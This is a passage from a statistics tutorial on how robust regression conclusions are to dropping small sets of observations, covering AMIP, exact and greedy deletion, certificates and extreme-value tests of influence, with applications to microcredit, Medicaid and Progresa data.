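| The result becomes significant in the opposite direction | The upper end of the 95% interval (estimate + 1.96 standard errors) |

The present value of the quantity is therefore the distance it has to move, and the authors call this distance the signal. The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. Compute every observation's influence score for the chosen quantity. If the quantity is an end of the interval, the score must also include the effect of the observation's weight on the standard error. Software can calculate these derivatives automatically.
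2. Sort the scores. Dropping an observation changes the quantity by roughly minus its score, so an analyst who wants to lower the quantity starts with the largest positive scores.
3. Add up the scores in that order. The analyst can stop at a fixed share of the data, written α, and read off the predicted change. Or the analyst can continue until the predicted change exceeds the signal, and read off how many observations that took.
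4. Drop those observations and refit.

The procedure requires running the original analysis, quickly calculating a score for each observation, sorting the scores and refitting the model once. In the Mexican microcredit trial, computing the scores took a fraction of a second. The effects below are changes in business profit, in dollars per fortnight.

| Households dropped, out of about 16,500 | Refitted effect | Standard error |
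|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 14 | −10.96 | 5.57 |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 |

Removing 14 households selected with AMIP makes the loss significant, and removing 15 selected the same way produces a significant gain. Dropping fewer than 0.1% of the households can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the loans.

### What a refit can prove

When the refitted quantity crosses the threshold, the check has found a set of observations whose removal overturns the conclusion. Errors in the influence scores don't affect this result, because the scores only guided the search and the refit is an ordinary run of the full analysis. The refit also gives a lower bound on the worst case, because the most damaging set of that size must do at least as much damage as the set AMIP found.

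If the refit does not overturn the conclusion, either no set of that size would, or one exists and the sort missed it, which Huang and colleagues show can happen. For example, to lower the slope in the tutoring data by dropping two pupils, AMIP picks pupil D, with a score of 0.034, and one of the two pupils with ten hours, who score 0.030 each. Dropping them lowers the slope only from 0.64 to 0.58, whereas dropping both ten-hour pupils would lower it to −0.80.

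For a single regression coefficient, an exact search no longer requires enumeration. Konrad and Kuschnig first strip out the other explanatory variables, by replacing x and y with the parts that those variables don't predict. If the only other term is an intercept, this means subtracting the means. Write x̃ for the stripped variable and r for the residual. With the stripped values held fixed, dropping a set lowers the coefficient by exactly

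(sum of x̃r over the dropped observations) / (sum of x̃² over the remaining observations)

AMIP in effect leaves the denominator at its full-sample value. The denominator actually shrinks as observations are dropped, so dropping several observations far from the mean of x changes the estimate more than their scores suggest. Konrad and Kuschnig find the set of k observations whose removal changes the estimate most, using a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967. The method starts with a guess, η, of the largest achievable change, ranks observations by x̃r + ηx̃², and takes the top k. The change from dropping that set becomes the next guess, and this repeats until the set stops changing. They prove that no other set of the same size produces a larger change. Each round takes time proportional to the number of observations.

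On the tutoring data, the method needs two rounds to reach the right pair. With η = 0 the ranking is the same as AMIP's, so it selects D and one ten-hour pupil, and their ratio is 0.094. With η = 0.094 the ten-hour pupils score 4.75 each against 2.79 for D, so the method selects both of them instead. It still greatly underestimates the fall in the slope, giving 0.16 where an ordinary refit gives 1.44, because it keeps the means of all six pupils and a refit recalculates them. The gap should be small in a large sample where the dropped set hardly shifts the means, but the analyst still needs a refit to confirm this.

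### Conclusions that failed and one that held

All seven microcredit trials in the paper originally found non-significant effects on profit, so their fragility is not very surprising. The Oregon Medicaid experiment is a stronger test. In 2008 the state held a lottery among 90,000 people on a waiting list for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Finkelstein and co-authors surveyed winners and losers a year later, with a sample of more than 20,000 people. They found significant improvements on all seven health measures that Broderick and colleagues later re-examined, most with p-values well below 0.01.

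The other experiment in the table below is Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. Angelucci and De Giorgi measured consumption among both the poor households and their better-off neighbours, who received nothing directly. The Progresa figures are for the last of three periods.

| Outcome | Effect (standard error) | Dropped to lose significance | Dropped to change the sign | Dropped to reverse significantly |
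|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 101 (0.43%) | 156 (0.67%) | 224 (0.96%) |
| Medicaid: not depressed | 0.023 (0.007) | 43 (0.19%) | 123 (0.53%) | 225 (0.97%) |
| Medicaid: days without impairment, past 30 | 0.381 (0.162) | 11 (0.05%) | 74 (0.34%) | 147 (0.67%) |
| Progresa: consumption of poor households | 33.86 (4.47) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) | 986 (9.37%) |
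| Progresa: consumption of non-poor households | 21.49 (9.41) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) | 92 (2.16%), refit fell short |

In the first row, removing fewer than 1% of the respondents turned an estimate almost six standard errors above zero significantly negative. The effect on poor households in Progresa was much harder to overturn. AMIP's search found no sign change at 5% removal, and a significant reversal required removing more than 9%. These larger percentages are less certain because AMIP's approximation was very good only up to about 2.5% removal in the paper's simulations. The refits prove that removing sets of these sizes overturns the result, but a smaller set could also do so.

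The estimate for non-poor households also shows that trimming outliers does not necessarily make a result robust. Angelucci and De Giorgi had already removed consumption values above 10,000, yet dropping three of the remaining households still changed whether the effect was significant. In the last cell, AMIP predicted a significant reversal, but the refit gave −10.8 with a standard error of 6.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. According to the AMIP paper, dropping a few more households would probably make the reversal significant.

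Results from other fields are similarly mixed. Shiffman and colleagues compared gene activity in gut cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Dropping less than 1% of the cells could change the result for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell could change it for hundreds. By contrast, *Assessing Robustness of Post-Estimation Quantities of Interest* (Delabie and Goplerud, 2025) cites a 2022 political science paper by Martinez whose main estimate became negligible only after 5.1% of the sample was removed.

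### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues explain this variation with three numbers called the signal, the noise and the shape. The noise is again the robust standard error multiplied by √N, which equals √(N × Σψᵢ²), where the ψᵢ are the influence scores. Rescaling every score to zᵢ = Nψᵢ / noise makes analyses with different units comparable. The rescaled scores average 0 because influence scores for a coefficient sum to 0, and the squares of the rescaled scores average 1.

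Suppose the analyst wants to lower a positive estimate by dropping the share α with the highest scores. The predicted fall is the sum of those scores, which is

noise × (1/N) × (sum of zᵢ over the dropped observations)

The part after "noise" is the shape. It equals α times the average z of the dropped observations, and depends only on how the scores are distributed. The sign of the estimate fails the check when the predicted fall is at least as large as the signal, or

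signal / noise ≤ shape

The shape has a ceiling. Let m be the average z of the dropped observations. Since all the z values together average zero, the remaining observations must average −αm/(1 − α). The average square of any group is at least the square of its average, and the overall average square is 1, so

1 ≥ αm² + (1 − α) × α²m²/(1 − α)² = αm²/(1 − α)

Hence m is at most √((1 − α)/α), and the shape, αm, is at most √(α(1 − α)). The shape reaches this maximum if all the dropped observations have one score and all the others share another. For α = 1% the maximum is 0.0995, while scores that follow a bell curve give a shape of 0.0266. Scores from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, give only 0.0022. Outliers still make an analysis more fragile, because the formula also includes the noise, which they raise by more than they lower the shape.

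In the Mexican data, the noise is 5.88 × √16,561, or about 757, and the signal is 4.55, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.0060. The household's score of 4.95 gives a shape of 4.95/757 = 0.0065, which is just above that ratio and so just enough to change the estimate's sign. This is close to 0.0078, the largest shape any single household among 16,561 could have.

Readers usually see a t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. The standard error is the noise divided by √N, so the rule for a change of sign becomes t ≤ shape × √N. For α = 1%, this gives the following limits.

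| Observations | Number dropped | Sign fails if t is at most (bell-curve scores) | Sign can fail only if t is at most (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.66 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 26.6 | 99.5 |

With 400 observations, AMIP will almost never predict that deleting four of them (1%) can change the sign of a significant estimate. With 10,000 observations, it predicts that deleting 1% can change the sign of an estimate with t = 2.5 even if the scores follow a bell curve, and it could predict the same for t = 9 if they don't. Significance is easier to overturn than the sign, because an estimate can lose significance at t-values up to 1.96 above the limit for a sign change if the standard error stays about the same. With 10,000 observations and bell-curve scores, a result with t = 4.5 would therefore lose significance.

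A t-statistic gives only a range, so the analyst has to compute the scores to find where an analysis falls within it. In the "health not poor" result, t is nearly 6 and the sample has about 23,000 people, so the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 0.04. That is well above the bell-curve limit of 0.027 for dropping 1% of the sample, but dropping 0.67% changed the estimate's sign.

More data do not remove this sensitivity, because each score shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the number of observations in the worst 1% grows in proportion to N. The result is different if the analyst fixes the number of dropped observations instead of the share. For k deletions, the ceiling on t is √(k(1 − k/N)), which stays below √k however large the sample is. By AMIP's prediction, reversing an estimate with t = 6 therefore takes more than 36 deletions, which is more than 9% of a sample of 400 but a negligible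 share of a sample of a million.

These limits apply to the linear prediction, and the actual change can exceed them when an observation has high leverage. In the five-point example, the slope was 3.9 infinitesimal jackknife standard errors from zero, yet dropping one observation reversed its sign.

The same algebra shows, as the paper also states, that for any fixed share of dropped data, a non-significant estimate always fails the check once the sample is large enough. The estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so moving it 1.96 standard errors further from zero is enough to make it significant. If the scores follow a bell curve and 1% of the data is removed, this becomes possible at around 5,400 observations. Someone who dropped the most influential 1% of the Mexican trial, about 165 households, could therefore have expected to overturn its null result, and the new information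 is that dropping 14 or 15 was enough.

### The dispute over worst-case deletion

A survey is unlikely to lose exactly the households that matter most, so AMIP is not useful to someone worried only about random losses. Delabie and Goplerud, who recommend the check and extend it to more kinds of model, concede that deleting a random set of the same size would generally have a much smaller impact. By the formulas above, when the analyst drops a random share α, the change in the estimate has a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)) standard errors, or a tenth of a standard error for 1%. Dropping the worst 1% of 10,000 observations with bell-curve scores moves the estimate by 2.66 standard errors, nearly 27 times as far.

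Medical researchers have had a similar argument about the fragility index, the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant trial result to lose significance. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) traces the index to a 2014 paper by Walsh and co-authors. Like AMIP, the index is based on the most damaging choice, but it changes outcomes instead of deleting observations.

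Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, object that this choice picks out unusual people. Their example is a study of 1,629 smokers in which 102 of the 428 who quit later died, against 216 of the 1,201 who continued. Quitting appears harmful, with a p-value of 0.01, and the fragility index is 6. All six patients come from those who quit and died, a group that makes up 6% of the study. They propose counting typical patients instead. Their measure is the smallest size at which a randomly chosen group has a better than even chance of containing patients whose changed outcomes would remove significance. It is 21 for the smoking study.

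When Alexander and colleagues added the number of years each person had smoked to the model, the p-value rose to 0.41, so the finding was no longer statistically significant even though no patient's outcome had changed. Neither count shows this problem with the original model.

Another complaint is that the fragility index mostly duplicates the information in the p-value. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* (2022) reports a rank correlation of −0.857 between the two across 66 trials in premature babies. *The weakness of fragility index exposed in an analysis of the traumatic brain injury management guidelines* (2020) cites simulations by Carter and co-authors in which the index rose with sample size although the true response rates stayed the same. They concluded that the index does not indicate the size of a treatment effect.

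Part of this complaint also applies to AMIP. Among analyses with the same sample size and shape, the share of data needed to change the sign depends only on t, so AMIP ranks them exactly as their p-values would. The problem with sample size doesn't apply if the analyst reports a share of the data rather than a count, because for a fixed true effect, signal divided by noise approaches a constant as N grows, while t grows with √N.

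That constant measures effect size, so one objection is that any small effect will look fragile. In a regression with one explanatory variable and equal error variances, the signal-to-noise ratio determines how much of the variation in the outcome the variable explains. At a ratio of 0.0995, the ceiling for removing 1% of the data, the variable explains just under 1% of the variation. AMIP therefore can't predict a change of sign at 1% removal unless the variable explains less than about 1%. Many useful policies have effects this small relative to the differences between people. An increase of 3 percentage points in the share of people whose health isn't poor could well justify a programme, even though insurance explains very little of the variation in health. Broderick and colleagues accept that small effects will look fragile, since even a correct model with clean data fails the check when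 the signal is low enough.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) object to fixed cut-offs, and also to judging influence by whether an estimate changes sign or significance. Such rules can flag stable effects and miss excessive influence.

Broderick and her co-authors defend the check by arguing that analysts rarely care only about the population they sampled. A policymaker applies the result later or somewhere else, to people who differ from the sample in ways that random sampling doesn't capture. Even within the original population, interviewers fail to find some households and others refuse to answer, and these losses may be related to the outcome. The review of neonatal trials gives this concern some support. More patients dropped out of follow-up than the fragility index in 42.4% of the trials, so the missing outcomes alone could in principle have changed the conclusion. *Dropping Just a Handful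 of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, a 2026 keynote abstract, makes the same argument for rankings of language models, because users' tasks will differ from those used to produce the ranking. It adds that many conclusions pass the check.

Broderick and colleagues also question whether an average is always the right target. Statisticians developed much of their theory of sampling error for agricultural trials, where the total yield is what matters. A farmer would be satisfied with a good harvest even if one plant produced all of it. But if one household received all the profit from a loan programme while its neighbours stayed poor, the average gain would be a bad guide to whether the programme worked. A check that shows the average depends on one household is useful there, regardless of how likely the survey was to lose that household.

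Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Delabie and Goplerud point out that a failed check shows that the result doesn't hold in some "nearby" populations, but doesn't show whether most small changes would undermine it. A failed check matters more if the nearby population is realistic. AMIP selects observations partly by their residuals, so the ones it drops may have nothing in common except outcomes that support the conclusion. If the dropped households mostly come from one region, or are the kind that interviewers tend to miss, the failure is more worrying. Broderick and colleagues don't test whether conclusions that fail the check also fail more often in new samples, so the link to generalisation still rests on argument.

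They advise researchers to keep a fragile result but treat it as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. They don't recommend changing the usual tests or intervals. If the signal-to-noise ratio is too low, they see no remedy except asking a different question or collecting different data.

Delabie and Goplerud are more hopeful about repairing the model. They simulated 1,000 observations from a curved relationship and fitted a straight line. Removing the ten most influential observations changed the line considerably, but when they fitted a curve and repeated the check, the result hardly changed. They suggest first comparing the dropped observations with the rest, for instance with a small decision tree, then allowing for curved effects, and then allowing for effects that differ between groups. If none of this explains the fragility, they recommend publishing the estimates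 with and without the influential observations and describing what the researcher tried.

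## Checking a data-dropping result

AMIP can miss a set of data points whose removal would overturn the conclusion. In least squares, an exact formula for the effect of dropping a set shows when this is likely.

### Why single effects do not add up

Let S be the set of dropped observations, X_S their rows, r_S their residuals in the original fit, and X₋S the rows that remain. By the same subtraction of normal equations that works for one observation, Konrad and Kuschnig obtain

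b − b₋S = (X₋S′X₋S)⁻¹ X_S′r_S

The product X_S′r_S is a sum with one term per dropped observation, but the inverse matrix that multiplies it depends on which observations remain. The effects of dropping observations separately therefore don't generally add up to the effect of dropping them together. AMIP instead uses (X′X)⁻¹, which is computed from all the observations. Exact single deletions use a different inverse for each observation, computed with only that observation missing.

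Pupils E and F in the tutoring data both have ten hours and a residual of 0.48. When all the dropped observations share the same x, the change in the slope simplifies to

(sum of their residuals) × (distance from x to the remaining mean) / (remaining sum of squared deviations of x)

The four remaining pupils have a mean of 2.5 hours and a sum of squared deviations of 5, so dropping the other two lowers the slope by 0.96 × 7.5 / 5 = 1.44. AMIP in effect uses the mean and sum of squared deviations for all six pupils, which are 5 and 80, and predicts a fall of 0.96 × 5 / 80 = 0.06.

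Leverage explains why correcting each pupil separately hardly helps. E and F each have a leverage of 0.48, so exact single deletion divides each predicted effect by 0.52, and the two effects add up to 0.12. For deleting two observations with the same x and the same residual together, the correct divisor is 1 − 2 × 0.48, or about 0.04. The joint effect is 1.44, so the interaction, the part that the separate effects don't explain, is 1.32.

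The interaction between two observations i and j depends on the hat matrix entry hᵢⱼ, the amount the fitted value of one rises when the outcome of the other rises by 1. Huang and colleagues show that |hᵢⱼ| never exceeds √(hᵢhⱼ), so two observations with low leverage interact little. A larger group can still interact strongly if its members lie close together.

### Three sets that a linear search misses

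Huang and colleagues simulated three datasets, each with 1,000 ordinary observations and at most ten others whose removal reverses the slope. They count a method as failing if dropping the observations it selects and refitting leaves the slope's sign unchanged.

In one dataset, the ordinary observations scatter around the line y = −x and a single outlier lies at x = y = 1,000,000. The slope is 1.00 with the outlier and −1.00 without it. AMIP, which ranks observations by influence score, drops an ordinary observation instead, and the slope stays at 1.00. The outlier's leverage is almost 1, so the fitted line passes within 0.002 of it. The outlier's influence score is this residual times a term that also shrinks as x grows, so moving an already distant outlier ten times further out makes its score about a hundred times smaller.

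Whether a refit helps depends on how far out the outlier lies. When the outlier is at x = y = 100, its score predicts that dropping it will change the estimate by 0.16, but the actual change is 1.85. Its score is still the highest, so AMIP selects it, and refitting without it shows the reversal. When the outlier is at x = y = 1,000,000, an ordinary observation has a higher score, so the refit leaves out the wrong observation. Computing the exact effect of deleting each observation on its own identifies the outlier at any distance.

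Another dataset has 1,010 observations, ten of them from a second group near x = 25. The slope within each group is −1, but the second group lies much higher, so the line through all the observations has a slope of 0.52. Without the second group, the slope is −0.99. AMIP and the sum of exact single effects both select eight observations from the second group and two ordinary ones. Dropping these leaves two second-group observations, which are enough to keep the refitted slope positive, at 0.28. The simulation's settings imply that each second-group observation has a leverage of about 0.10, but that the ten have a joint leverage of about 0.96. Exact single deletion therefore enlarges each predicted effect by a factor of only 1.1, while dropping all ten together requires a factor of about 26.

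In the last dataset, ten observations mask poor conditioning, meaning that x varies too little among the rest to determine the slope well. The rest have x values with a standard deviation of about 0.03 and show no relationship between x and y. The ten lie near x = −1 and y = −9 and supply about ten elevenths of the variation in x. The slope is 7.40 with these ten and −1.04 without them. AMIP and the sum of exact single effects both select a mixture of the two groups, and dropping it leaves the slope at 5.38.

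The −1.04 is not evidence of a negative relationship, because its standard error is about 1. The refit shows only that the other 1,000 observations can't determine the slope. (The paper's detailed results give 0.59 and 8.45 as the full-data slopes in the last two cases, but the sign changes are the same.)

### Greedy removal and mathematical programming

A greedy search drops the single most influential observation, refits, recomputes every observation's influence, and repeats. Each refit removes some of the masking. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this in 2021 to find most influential sets, using exact single-deletion effects. Huang and colleagues add greedy AMIP, a version that takes less compute and ranks observations by influence score.

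The two versions give different answers on the tutoring data. Exact deletion first drops a ten-hour pupil, because that lowers the slope to 0.58, while dropping pupil D would lower it only to 0.60. It then drops the other ten-hour pupil, and the slope falls to −0.80. Greedy AMIP first drops D, who has the highest score, so it can't reach the right pair in two steps.

Mathematical programming instead searches for the whole set at once. It gives every observation a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest total weight at which the coefficient of interest is zero:

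maximise Σwᵢ, subject to Σwᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ′b) = 0 and a coefficient of interest in b equal to 0

The equation requires b to be the least-squares estimate under those weights. This is difficult to solve because the unknown weights multiply the unknown coefficients. NetApprox, by Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi, tries a finite grid of values for b and solves an ordinary linear program for each, but the number of programs rises steeply with the number of variables.

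In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) give the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver that repeatedly divides the space of solutions and bounds the best result in each part. Each observation is either dropped (weight 0) or kept (weight 1), but restricting the weights to these two values slows the solver greatly. On a dataset of 504 observations, the restricted search took more than 30 minutes to find a set of 187 to drop. Allowing fractional weights and then rounding everything below 1 down to 0 produced a set of 28 within seconds. A "warm start" begins the 0-or-1 search from the fractional solution.

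The table shows how each method did on Huang and colleagues' simulated and real datasets. The times are from a separate simulation with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, run on a laptop-class processor.

| Method | One outlier | Second group | Poor conditioning | Mouse genes | House prices | Sparrows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | found | 0.03 s |
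| Exact single effects, added | found | missed | missed | missed | missed | found | 0.05 s |
| Greedy AMIP | missed | found | found | found | found | found | 63 s |
| Greedy exact deletion | found | found | found | found | found | found | 76 s |
| NetApprox | found | found | found | found | found | missed | 60 min |
| Gurobi, weights of 0 or 1 | missed | missed | missed | missed | found | missed | 4 min |
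| Gurobi, warm start | found | found | found | missed | found | missed | over 1 hour with 10 variables |

The gene data come from 65,539 cells in the mouse visual cortex. Dropping 172 of them (0.26%) moves the slope of one gene's activity on another's from 0.536 to −0.003. AMIP could drop up to 656 cells but lowered the slope only to 0.355. The warm-started solver also failed to change the sign, but this matters much less because dropping its 172 cells lowered the slope to 0.0015.

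In a regression of price on swimming pool area for 340 houses in Ames, Iowa, dropping three sales changes the slope from 208 to −7. Dropping the three sales that AMIP selected lowers it only to 40. In the sparrow data, dropping one bird out of about 130 changes the coefficient on head length from −0.69 to 0.40. AMIP selected the right bird but predicted a coefficient of −0.40, so an analyst who didn't refit the model would have missed the change of sign.

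These results don't show how often each method fails in practice, because Huang and colleagues were looking for failures. They thinned the housing and sparrow data so that the decisive observations made up about 1% of the data. All seven methods succeeded on two other ecological datasets.

Greedy search can also fail, although Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which exact greedy deletion does. Their artificial counterexamples have 1,000 observations at exactly x = 0 and ten near x = −1. If the ten lie exactly on a line, greedy AMIP removes nine but misses the last, because the fitted line then passes almost through it and leaves almost no residual. If the ten lie almost on top of each other, exact greedy deletion fails too, because removing any one of them hardly moves the line, so the search keeps removing ordinary observations instead. Both methods can also miss fragility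 caused by categorical variables. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) started with a robust simulated regression that included an indicator for about 1% of the observations. Slightly changing the indicator's values made the regression extremely fragile, but neither AMIP nor greedy removal detected this.

Greedy exact deletion is fast in least squares because the leverage formula gives the effect of deleting any one observation without a refit. In a model without such a formula, dropping 750 of 75,000 observations this way would take about 56 million refits, compared with 750 for greedy AMIP.

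### Certificates

Any set of data points whose removal overturns the conclusion gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest such set. Some researchers have mistaken this bound for the minimum. Eubank and Fresh studied incarceration in the American South after the end of the segregation laws and reported, using AMIP, that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to overturn their result. Freund and Hopkins found that removing a set of under 6% is enough. They also found that removing about 3% of the data overturns Martinez's result on political freedom and reported economic growth, which had seemed to require removing about 5%.

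A certificate proves a lower bound on the number of observations that must be dropped to reverse the sign of an estimate in a particular dataset. It requires no assumptions about where the data came from.

In simple designs, sorting the outcomes is enough to find the exact minimum number of people whose removal reverses an estimate's sign. Suppose the only explanatory variable is whether someone received a treatment, and the estimated effect is positive. For any fixed number of treated and untreated people to drop, removing the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest reduces the estimate most. Checking every split of a given total is fast, and a binary search over totals finds the smallest one that reverses the sign. Freund and Hopkins solved all seven microcredit trials this way, and in several of them found smaller sets than AMIP had. A similar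 method works for difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

Certificates for general regressions are much harder to compute. Moitra and Rohatgi obtained useful ones only for regressions with at most three variables. On two-variable problems from the Boston Housing data, their upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other in only 8% of cases. Freund and Hopkins raised that to 94% with Gurobi. But in a simulated dataset of 1,000 observations with four variables and a strong linear trend, Gurobi could not rule out that removing a very small set would reverse the sign. A method based on eigenvalues certified that a reversal required removing at least 10% of that data, but it gave no improvement on real datasets.

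Rubinstein and Hopkins extended certificates to real regressions with hundreds of variables by bounding AMIP's error. They rescale the variables so that X′X becomes the identity matrix. The exact effect of dropping S is then the sum of its influence scores plus a correction, which satisfies

|correction| ≤ ‖X_S′X_S e‖ × ‖X_S′r_S‖ / (1 − λ)

Here e is the unit vector in the direction of the coefficient of interest, and the double bars denote a vector's length. λ is the largest eigenvalue of X_S′X_S, which measures the set's joint leverage. Sorting the scores gives their largest possible sum over any set of size k. The algorithm bounds each part of the correction separately over all sets of that size, using sorted inner products between observations. If the largest sum plus the combined bound on the correction is smaller than the coefficient, dropping k observations cannot reverse its sign.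 The certificate is usually conservative because different sets may maximize the different parts.

Small categories limit how many deletions the basic method can certify. Martinez's data include a separate indicator for each country and only eight observations for Montenegro. Dropping all eight makes the matrix impossible to invert, so the basic method can't certify anything beyond seven deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins' second algorithm avoids this problem by subtracting each category's averages from its observations. It then tracks how deletions shift those averages and searches over the ways of dividing k deletions among categories.

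| Regression | Observations | Certified minimum | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political freedom and reported growth | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Progresa: non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa: non-poor households, last period | 4,191 | 20 | 26 |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Medicaid: health not poor | 23,361 | 40 | 149 |
| Medicaid: not depressed | 23,147 | 32 | 116 |

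Across the 14 regressions examined, the smallest known set was between 1 and 3.8 times the certified minimum. For "health not poor", the smallest set whose removal reverses the sign contains between 0.17% and 0.64% of respondents. The certificate rules out reversal by dropping a handful of people, but 0.17% is still a very small share of a survey.

The Progresa certificates apply to modified regressions. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 921 records with missing or implausible entries. For the poor households, they also replaced land owned with a logarithmic version, because about 50 of more than 10,000 households accounted for over 80% of the variable's variance. With the original variable, the bound became very loose after about 50 removals. All of these certificates concern the sign of a coefficient, so none guarantees that the result stays statistically significant. The computation is also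 demanding, since the Medicaid regressions each took 7 to 9 minutes and 34 to 52 gigabytes of memory.

### Is the influence larger than chance would produce?

Even in a clean random sample, the most influential set of observations will have a large effect, because it is chosen for having the largest effect among a huge number of candidates. Konrad and Kuschnig test whether the observed maximum is too large to be explained by this selection. They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random quantities much as the central limit theorem describes their average.

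Two families of distributions matter here. Under the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the maximum exceeds a value δ is

p = 1 − exp(−e^(−(δ − a)/b))

where a sets the location and b the scale. Far into the tail, this probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time δ rises by b. Under the Fréchet distribution it falls much more slowly, in proportion to δ^(−ξ), so enormous influence is rare but not absurd.

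The choice between a Fréchet and a Gumbel limit depends on the size of the dropped set and on the tails of the data. If the set size stays fixed as the sample grows, and either x or the residuals have heavy tails (extreme values whose probability falls only as a power of their size), the limit is Fréchet. The heavier of the two tails determines its shape ξ. If neither has heavy tails, the limit is Gumbel. It is also Gumbel if the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks to zero, provided the product of x and the residual has finite variance. A fixed share such as 1% strictly fits neither case, although Konrad and Kuschnig apply the test to one such set.

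The test has three steps:

1. Estimate how heavy the tails are and choose the distribution.
2. Set aside the suspected set, divide the remaining observations into M blocks, and find the largest influence in each block. Fit a and b to these maxima. For the Gumbel, add b × log M to a, because the largest value in a block is on average smaller than the largest in the full sample.
3. Compute the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

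One application concerns Nunn and Puga's claim that rugged terrain helps economies in Africa but not elsewhere. Kuschnig and co-authors had shown that the result loses significance without the Seychelles and any one of four other countries. Dropping the Seychelles and Rwanda changes the estimate by 0.070. With a = 0.028 and b = 0.006, the formula gives p = 0.001 for this change. Dropping the Seychelles alone gives a p-value below 0.001, but dropping the Seychelles and Lesotho gives 0.216, because dropping Lesotho partly offsets the change.

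Konrad and Kuschnig say this resolves the controversy. It does support treating the Seychelles separately, but it can't establish what the relationship is in the other countries. Their test also assumes that the explanatory variables and residuals are independent.

Their other applications show how little a change of sign reveals about whether influence is excessive.

| Regression coefficient | Dropped | Estimate before and after | Test result |
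|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows: head and leg length | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 → 0.219 | Excessive, p < 0.001 |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 6 of 506 | −0.108 → −0.035 | Excessive, p = 0.001 |
| Law School: "Other" race | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 → −0.022 | Excessive, p = 0.019 |
| Law School: "Other" race | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 → 0.112 | Not excessive |
| Adult Income: male | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 → 0.099 | Not excessive |

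In the Law School data, dropping 77 observations turns a significant negative coefficient into a significant positive one, but the test does not reject the hypothesis that chance could produce this much influence in a set of that size. Dropping 17 only halves the coefficient, yet the test rejects the hypothesis. A conclusion can therefore depend on a few observations even when their influence is no greater than chance would produce. Only the Boston result uses the Fréchet distribution, because crime rates have a heavy tail. With the estimated shape of about 3.4, an extreme influence becomes only about 11 times rarer when its size doubles.

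The test can also miss influential observations whose effects cancel out. In a dataset on crime in US communities, four observations together had a p-value of 0.49. Dropping two of them raised the coefficient by more than 22% (p < 0.001), and then dropping the other two lowered it by more than 10% (p = 0.014). Konrad and Kuschnig designed the test to be conservative, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a set is harmless. An analyst who tests several sets or coefficients also needs to correct for multiple testing.

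### An order of work

1. Write down the conclusion, its threshold and the largest share of data worth dropping before running a search.
2. Plot the data, and plot residuals against leverage. The decisive observations in all three of Huang and colleagues' simulations are obvious in such plots.
3. For a single treatment indicator or a difference-in-differences design, compute the exact minimum by sorting. For other least-squares regressions, use greedy exact deletion. For slower models, use greedy AMIP if the refits are affordable and ordinary AMIP otherwise.
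4. Drop the selected set and refit, even if the method predicts no change.
5. If the conclusion is the sign of a least-squares coefficient, compute a certificate, particularly when the search has found nothing.
6. If a small set overturns the conclusion, find out what its members have in common and test whether their influence is excessive. The sparrow with the largest effect may have had its head and leg measurements swapped, which is a reason to correct or exclude the record. A set of genuine observations calls for separate analysis, and Konrad and Kuschnig advise publishing results with and without it. They advise against pulling extreme values towards the rest of the data.

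| Outcome | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| The refit reverses the sign | "Dropping these k observations reverses the sign." | "At least k observations must go", or "the true effect has the opposite sign" |
| The search finds no such set | "This search found no set of up to k observations that reverses the sign." | "The result is robust to dropping any k observations." |
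| A certificate covers k deletions | "In this dataset and specification, no set of k observations can reverse the sign." | "The result will hold in other populations", or "it will stay significant" |
| The influence test rejects | "This set has more influence than random sampling would usually produce." | "These observations are errors." |
| The influence test does not reject | "We found no evidence of excessive influence." | "The conclusion does not depend on these observations." |

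For Martinez's regression, a search and a certificate together put the size of the smallest set of observations whose removal reverses the sign at between 29 and 110, or 0.7% to 2.8% of the data.

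## Predicting the effect of a changed specification

An influence score is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the weight on an observation. The same calculation works for any other number in the estimating equation, including one that describes the specification. An analyst can therefore predict, without refitting, how a slightly different specification would change the estimate.

### A specification choice as a number

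Write the estimating equation as g(θ, δ) = 0, where θ contains the parameters and δ is a number that describes the specification. Let δ = 0 be the specification the analyst used. Differentiating this equation in the same way as for observation weights gives

dθ/dδ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂δ

In the tutoring data, forcing the line through zero raised the slope from 0.64 to 0.92. An analyst can make this change gradually by penalising the intercept, a. Instead of minimising only the sum of squared residuals, the analyst minimises that sum plus δa². A larger penalty pulls the intercept closer to zero. With b as the slope, the estimating equations are

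Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ) − δa = 0

Σxᵢ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ) = 0

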